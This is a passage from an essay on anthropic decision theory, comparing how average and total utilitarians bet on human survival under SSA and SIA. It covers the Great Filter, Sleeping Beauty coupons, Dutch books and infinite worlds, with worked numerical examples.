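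People can also have reasons to prevent extinction that neither kind of utilitarian recognises. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* contrasts the view that survival matters because it allows more flourishing lives with the view that humanity, like other valuable things, is worth conserving for its own sake. Someone who holds the second view might work hard for human survival regardless of how much she would pay for a coupon whose payout depends on it.

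The case is different if extinction is painful. In a 2012 exchange, a reader asked Armstrong whether average utilitarians wouldn't worry about the suffering of the people who face doom. He agreed that they would if humanity ended in something like a slow collapse of civilisation. The suffering would greatly lower the average because few people would ever have lived, while any benefits in a surviving world would be spread over many more. An average utilitarian would therefore refuse a higher risk of doom in return for other gains. A total utilitarian might accept one, for example by switching on a reactor that could give all future generations free energy but had a small chance of a catastrophic meltdown.

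This comparison leaves out the lives that extinction would prevent, which matter a great deal to a total utilitarian if they are worth living. The reactor also benefits everyone in the future, so averaging over a larger population does little to reduce the benefit per person. Suppose each life contains 100 units of wellbeing and a collapse would lower wellbeing by 10 units per person, averaged over everyone who had ever lived. Switching on the reactor lowers the chance of survival from 50% to 49%, but if humanity survives, 8ω later people each gain g units.

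- For the average utilitarian, the expected gain is 0.49 × (8/9)g and the expected loss is 0.01 × 10, so she switches the reactor on if g is above about 0.23.
- For the total utilitarian, the expected gain is 0.49 × 8ωg and the expected loss is 0.01 × (800ω + 10ω), so she does so only if g is above about 2.1.

With these numbers, the average utilitarian is much more willing to take the risk than the total utilitarian. She becomes the more cautious one only if the collapse reduces welfare by more than 100 units per person, which would make the average life in the doomed history worse than no life.

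## What the result shows about SSA and SIA, and where it fails

A total utilitarian can also act as if doom were more likely than she believes, when more people face her choice in the world where extinction is likely. The best-known example involves the Great Filter, Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops almost all lifeless planets from producing a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. The filter may be early, perhaps at the origin of life, in which case we have already passed it, or late, in which case many civilisations get as far as ours and then die out.

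Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argued that SIA favours a late filter, because more civilisations reach our stage if the filter comes after it. Taking our stage of development into account therefore does not cancel SIA's support for a late filter, whereas taking our birth rank into account cancels its boost to larger populations in the ordinary doomsday argument.

Armstrong translated this argument into ADT in his 2018 post on anthropic paradoxes. Suppose that an early and a late filter are equally likely. If the filter is early, n civilisations reach our stage and all of them survive. If it is late, 9n civilisations reach our stage and each has a 99% chance of dying out within ten years. Someone in each civilisation can consume c now or s in twenty years, and they all choose alike. For a total utilitarian, the expected values are

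consuming now: ½(nc + 9nc) = 5nc

waiting: ½(ns + 0.09ns) = 0.545ns.

She therefore waits only if s is more than about 9.2c. By the objective odds, her civilisation has a 50.5% chance of surviving, which would justify waiting if s were more than about 2c. A follower of SIA would also require about 9.2c, since SIA raises the probability of a late filter from 0.5 to 0.9 and so lowers the probability of survival to 0.109. An average utilitarian who averaged only over the people offered this choice would require only about 2c, so here the total utilitarian seems more afraid of doom than the average utilitarian.

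She would also pay more to prevent extinction. In another version of the problem, Armstrong let each civilisation buy protection against a late filter that would otherwise destroy it with probability d. If survival is worth V and she considers only her own civilisation, she will pay up to 0.5dV. But suppose there is one civilisation when the filter is early and nine when it is late, and all of them decide alike. The policy then wastes one payment in the first case and protects nine civilisations in the second, so she will pay up to 0.9dV.

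Armstrong at first accepted Grace's argument, but in *SIA won't doom you* (2010) he objected that its conclusion depends on the prior probabilities. He imagined two worlds with an early filter and two with a late one. In each pair, one world has twice as many civilisations like ours as the other. If all four worlds are equally likely, SIA favours the larger world in each pair and leaves the probability of a late filter at 1/2. With some other priors, SIA lowers it, in one of his examples from 90% to about 88%. Grace replied that he had made some early-filter worlds larger to get this result, and that SIA favours a late filter for any given size of world. Armstrong answered that SIA also favours worlds with no filter, in which life everywhere started late and many civilisations have only just reached our stage. He still expected SIA to make doom slightly more likely.

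"Slightly" may be an understatement. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* cites work in which Sandberg and colleagues found over 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty about how often life begins. With that much uncertainty, SIA weighs overwhelmingly against theories on which life like ours is extremely rare. The same piece argues that the doomsday conclusion still doesn't follow if we might be living in a simulation.

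### Outsiders in the average

The average utilitarian's apparent fear of doom fades as she counts more outsiders who exist either way. With 7ω aliens in the average, her revealed probability of survival rose from 0.1 to 0.33. With B outsiders, it is

p′ = [p/(Ω + B)] / [p/(Ω + B) + (1 − p)/(ω + B)].

With p = 1/2, ω = 1, Ω = 9 and B = 91, this is about 0.48, so her bets nearly match her beliefs.

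Outsiders also change the most she will pay for the Sleeping Beauty coupon. With N outsiders in the average, her limit is (2 + 2N)/(4 + 3N) pounds, which is 50p with no outsiders, 65p with ten, and approaches 67p as N grows. Armstrong points out that SSA's answers likewise move towards those of SIA as the reference class gets larger. In both bets, outsiders bring the average utilitarian's price closer to the total utilitarian's.

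*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) proves that as the unaffected population grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up how far each person's wellbeing lies above a fixed level. Here the level is the unaffected population's average wellbeing. A pound for someone who will exist anyway adds the same amount to the sum whatever the level is, so the average utilitarian comes to bet like a total utilitarian.

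They also argue that the unaffected population is enormous. Assuming that 100 billion wild mammals are alive at any time and a tenth of them die each year, they estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. The average utilitarian who was 95% confident that there would be 200 trillion humans rather than 200 billion demanded a payout of about £54 if humanity survived in exchange for giving up a certain pound. If she includes these mammals in her average, she demands only about £1.05.

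She might object that a mouse should count for less than a human. Tarsney and Thomas calculate that weighting animals by lifespan and the number of neurons in the cortex would reduce the total to about 10¹³, in which case she would demand about £2.08. Her fear would also return if humanity's future were large enough. They cite an estimate that a spacefaring civilisation could support 10⁵² lives, which would make the mammals irrelevant. The inhabitants of alien civilisations beyond our reach might outnumber even those lives, but Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident about this.

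She could instead average only over people whose lives are still to come. But then two average utilitarians can end up with an outcome that both like less than another available one. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, the first agent creates either a person with wellbeing 0 who lives now or a person with wellbeing −1 who lives later. The second agent then creates either three later people with wellbeing 5 or one with wellbeing 6. If the first agent created the person at 0, the second ignores that past life and creates the one person at 6. If the first agent created the person at −1, the second counts that future life and creates the three people at 5, because they raise the average more. For the first agent, the average is 3 if she creates the person at 0 and 3.5 if she creates the person at −1, so she creates the person at −1. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed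 by the three people at 5.

Choosing whom to average over is therefore as troublesome as choosing a reference class. It is easier to accept, though, that deciding whether mice matter should affect someone's preferences than her estimate of how long humanity will last.

Counting outsiders can instead make an average utilitarian do more to prevent extinction. If she counts only humans and every life is equally good, she would give up nothing to prevent a painless extinction. But Tarsney and Thomas think it plausible that small animals make up most of the unaffected population and that their average wellbeing is close to zero. Good human lives would then raise the average, and she would value human survival almost as a total utilitarian does.

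### Can bets show which assumption someone holds?

In his 2012 debate on LessWrong, Armstrong related values to probabilities by asking how much a person thinks her choice affects. Someone who believes in "individual impact" thinks her choice is uncorrelated with her copies' choices, while someone who believes in "total impact" thinks it controls them all. He said that a total utilitarian who follows ADT acts like a follower of SIA who believes in individual impact, or like a follower of SSA who believes in total impact. An average utilitarian acts like a follower of SSA who believes in individual impact. If Beauty adds up all the gains and losses she thinks she controls, the most she would pay for her coupon is as follows.

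| | Individual impact | Total impact |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50p | 67p |
| SIA | 67p | 80p |

The 80p price counts the second waking twice, once in the probability and once in the winnings. A Beauty who bought at 75p would lose an average of 12.5p per experiment. But two different combinations lead to 67p, so Armstrong thought you cannot tell from behaviour which probability is correct. The usual argument for consistent probabilities, that you will otherwise lose money needlessly, doesn't favour either combination. He concluded that whether to have a theory of anthropic probability at all is a matter of taste.

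Other work suggests that the choice between SSA and SIA is less a matter of taste than this. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) starts from a proof by Briggs (2010). A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Briggs proved that if Beauty has the same information every time she wakes, she is safe from Dutch books when she combines SIA's answer of 1/3 with causal decision theory, or SSA's answer of 1/2 with evidential decision theory.

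Conitzer drops that assumption. In his version, Beauty wakes on both days. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

- Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin comes up "grey".
- Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if it comes up "opposite".

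If she takes every bet, she loses 2 however the coins land. The first bet is favourable, so everyone takes it. When she wakes in a white room, SSA and SIA both give "opposite" a probability of 2/3. A causal decision theorist expects a return of 22 and refuses to pay 24. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she accepts here, she would also accept in a black room. She expects to gain 18 with probability 2/3 and lose 24 with probability 1/3, so she accepts and ends up with the guaranteed loss. An ADT agent can treat the two rooms as linked and still avoid that loss, but only if she keeps the probability of "opposite" at 1/2. She then expects to lose 3 by accepting, so she refuses.

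This favours pairing SIA with causal decision theory. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) also supports that pairing. It restates a result by Piccione and Rubinstein for problems in which only exact copies make linked choices. In these problems, a causal decision theorist who follows SIA can always endorse, when she acts, the plan she would have wanted to commit to beforehand. The paper extends the result to agents who only resemble her, provided that their behaviour varies smoothly with hers. It also describes cases with abrupt changes in which no reasonable theory of self-locating belief would let her endorse that plan.

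Being able to endorse the best plan doesn't guarantee choosing it. In one example, a prisoner decides how often to cooperate with a twin who imitates her imperfectly. She can endorse the best plan, cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, but she can also endorse the worst, cooperating with a probability of about 0.36. Even so, someone who already accepts causal decision theory has a reason beyond taste to prefer SIA.

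Armstrong answers that Dutch books rest on an assumption about how much copies value one another. Hitchcock's 2004 set of bets, which Conitzer also describes, illustrates this. A Beauty who follows SSA and causal decision theory makes a bet on Sunday that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. Each time she wakes, she makes another that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. She loses 5 overall either way. But if she averages the two losses on tails instead of adding them, she gains 5 on tails, so the loss is no longer guaranteed. Averaging makes sense if the copies are separate people, but it is hard to defend if both losses come out of one bank account.

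### The survival bet has no copies

Armstrong's equivalences fail in the survival bet because an early human who knows her birth rank has no copies. SSA lowers the probability of survival by putting later people in her reference class. These people know they live later and can't buy the coupon, so she can't offset the lower probability by assuming she controls their choices. The table shows the most she would pay for a £1 coupon on survival if she simply maximised expected utility.

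| Her probability of survival | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (SIA) | 50p | 10p |
| 0.1 (SSA, with all humans in the reference class) | 10p | 1.2p |

Anyone who knows that a bettor is a total utilitarian can therefore tell from her price whether she assumes SSA or SIA. Both ADT prices are in the top row, so ADT agrees with SIA here and is not neutral between the two assumptions. An average utilitarian who accepts the doomsday argument has two reasons to bet on doom, one from her beliefs and one from her values, and together they lower her price to 1.2p. Under ADT, she has only the reason that comes from her values.

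Armstrong's requirement of consistency over time explains why ADT takes this side. Before anyone knows her rank, a total utilitarian would want early people to buy at any price up to 50p, because the same number of early people gain or lose in either history. If she follows SSA, she will refuse to pay more than 10p once she learns she is early, so she would pay beforehand to bind herself to the original plan. A defender of SSA could say that learning her rank gave her new evidence, but she knew all along that somebody would hold that rank, and as a total utilitarian she doesn't care whether it is her. This is a good argument against people with impersonal values acting on SSA, and it doesn't rely on linked decisions.

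The result supports Armstrong's account of selfish agents less well. Armstrong says that SSA-like behaviour comes from average utilitarians and from "psychologically" selfish agents, but works through the doomsday bet only for average utilitarians. A psychologically selfish Beauty bets like a follower of SSA because she ignores the second copy's winnings. An early human has no second copy. She exists in both histories and wants the pound equally in each, so she pays 50p and does not bet as if doom were more likely.

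### What should she believe?

Someone with no bets to make may still want to know how likely extinction is. One defender of SIA says he may eventually adopt an updateless decision theory, under which his choices would no longer follow his anthropic probabilities, but he doesn't want to give up those probabilities. People who reject the values and decision theory that make anthropic probabilities unnecessary for action can still ask whether to believe the doomsday argument.

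Armstrong replies by asking what the probability is for, since he can recommend a decision once he knows the options and the person's values. He also replies that questions about which person you are may have no answer. For example, he asks whether you have a 50% chance of dying soon if you and an identical copy are about to merge. He once thought anthropic probabilities were meaningful and favoured SIA, but puzzles like this helped change his mind.

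The puzzles are good reasons to doubt that Beauty's question has an answer, but they don't apply to extinction. Humanity will either survive or not, and an early human who knows her rank isn't wondering which of several copies she is. Armstrong makes a claim about what to believe when he writes, in the introduction to his 2017 paper, that there is "no reason to fear extinction more than what objective probabilities imply". The betting results can't establish this claim, because they take p as given and don't show whether birth rank should change it. A follower of SSA can accept those results and still think that p is too high.

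A commenter suggested testing the argument by asking one person for their month of birth and using the answer to estimate the number of months in a year. September, the ninth month, gives an estimate of 18, which is not far off. Armstrong agreed that this kind of reasoning works when the priors are fixed and it is clear what you are learning. He objects to treating yourself as the person drawn at random, and to support that objection he needs an argument against SSA that doesn't depend on bets.

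Philosophers who work on anthropic probability seem to have reacted similarly. Armstrong recalled that the journals that rejected his paper either thought it unimportant or were committed to probabilities and disliked his approach, although some came close to accepting it. He said these philosophers saw him as "asking and answering the wrong question" while calling their own question meaningless.

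### Infinite worlds

If the universe contains infinitely many observers, SSA and SIA both break down, and SIA fails even if only the *expected* number is infinite. Armstrong counts this in favour of ADT, which he says works as usual if utilities are bounded or there are finitely many options. Bounded utilities would be enough, but a total utilitarian's utilities are unbounded. Having finitely many options doesn't help her if each one leads to an infinite or undefined total. The average utilitarian has to define the average of an infinite population before she can work out how a pound would change it.

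Tarsney and Thomas suggest a partial solution. If two infinite populations differ only in a finite part, an average utilitarian could compare them using the critical-level theory that her view approaches as the number of outsiders grows. She would then value a pound equally whether or not humanity survived, and would bet at p. But she would still need to define the average wellbeing of the infinite background to decide how much survival was worth.

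The SIA reply to the doomsday argument is also less secure in an infinite universe. A commenter on *SIA won't doom you* pointed out that SIA gives no reason to favour one infinite world over another for having more civilisations like ours, because they all have infinitely many. This removes Grace's reason to expect a late filter. But it also removes the boost meant to cancel the effect of our early birth rank, so the commenter concluded that the original doomsday argument returns.
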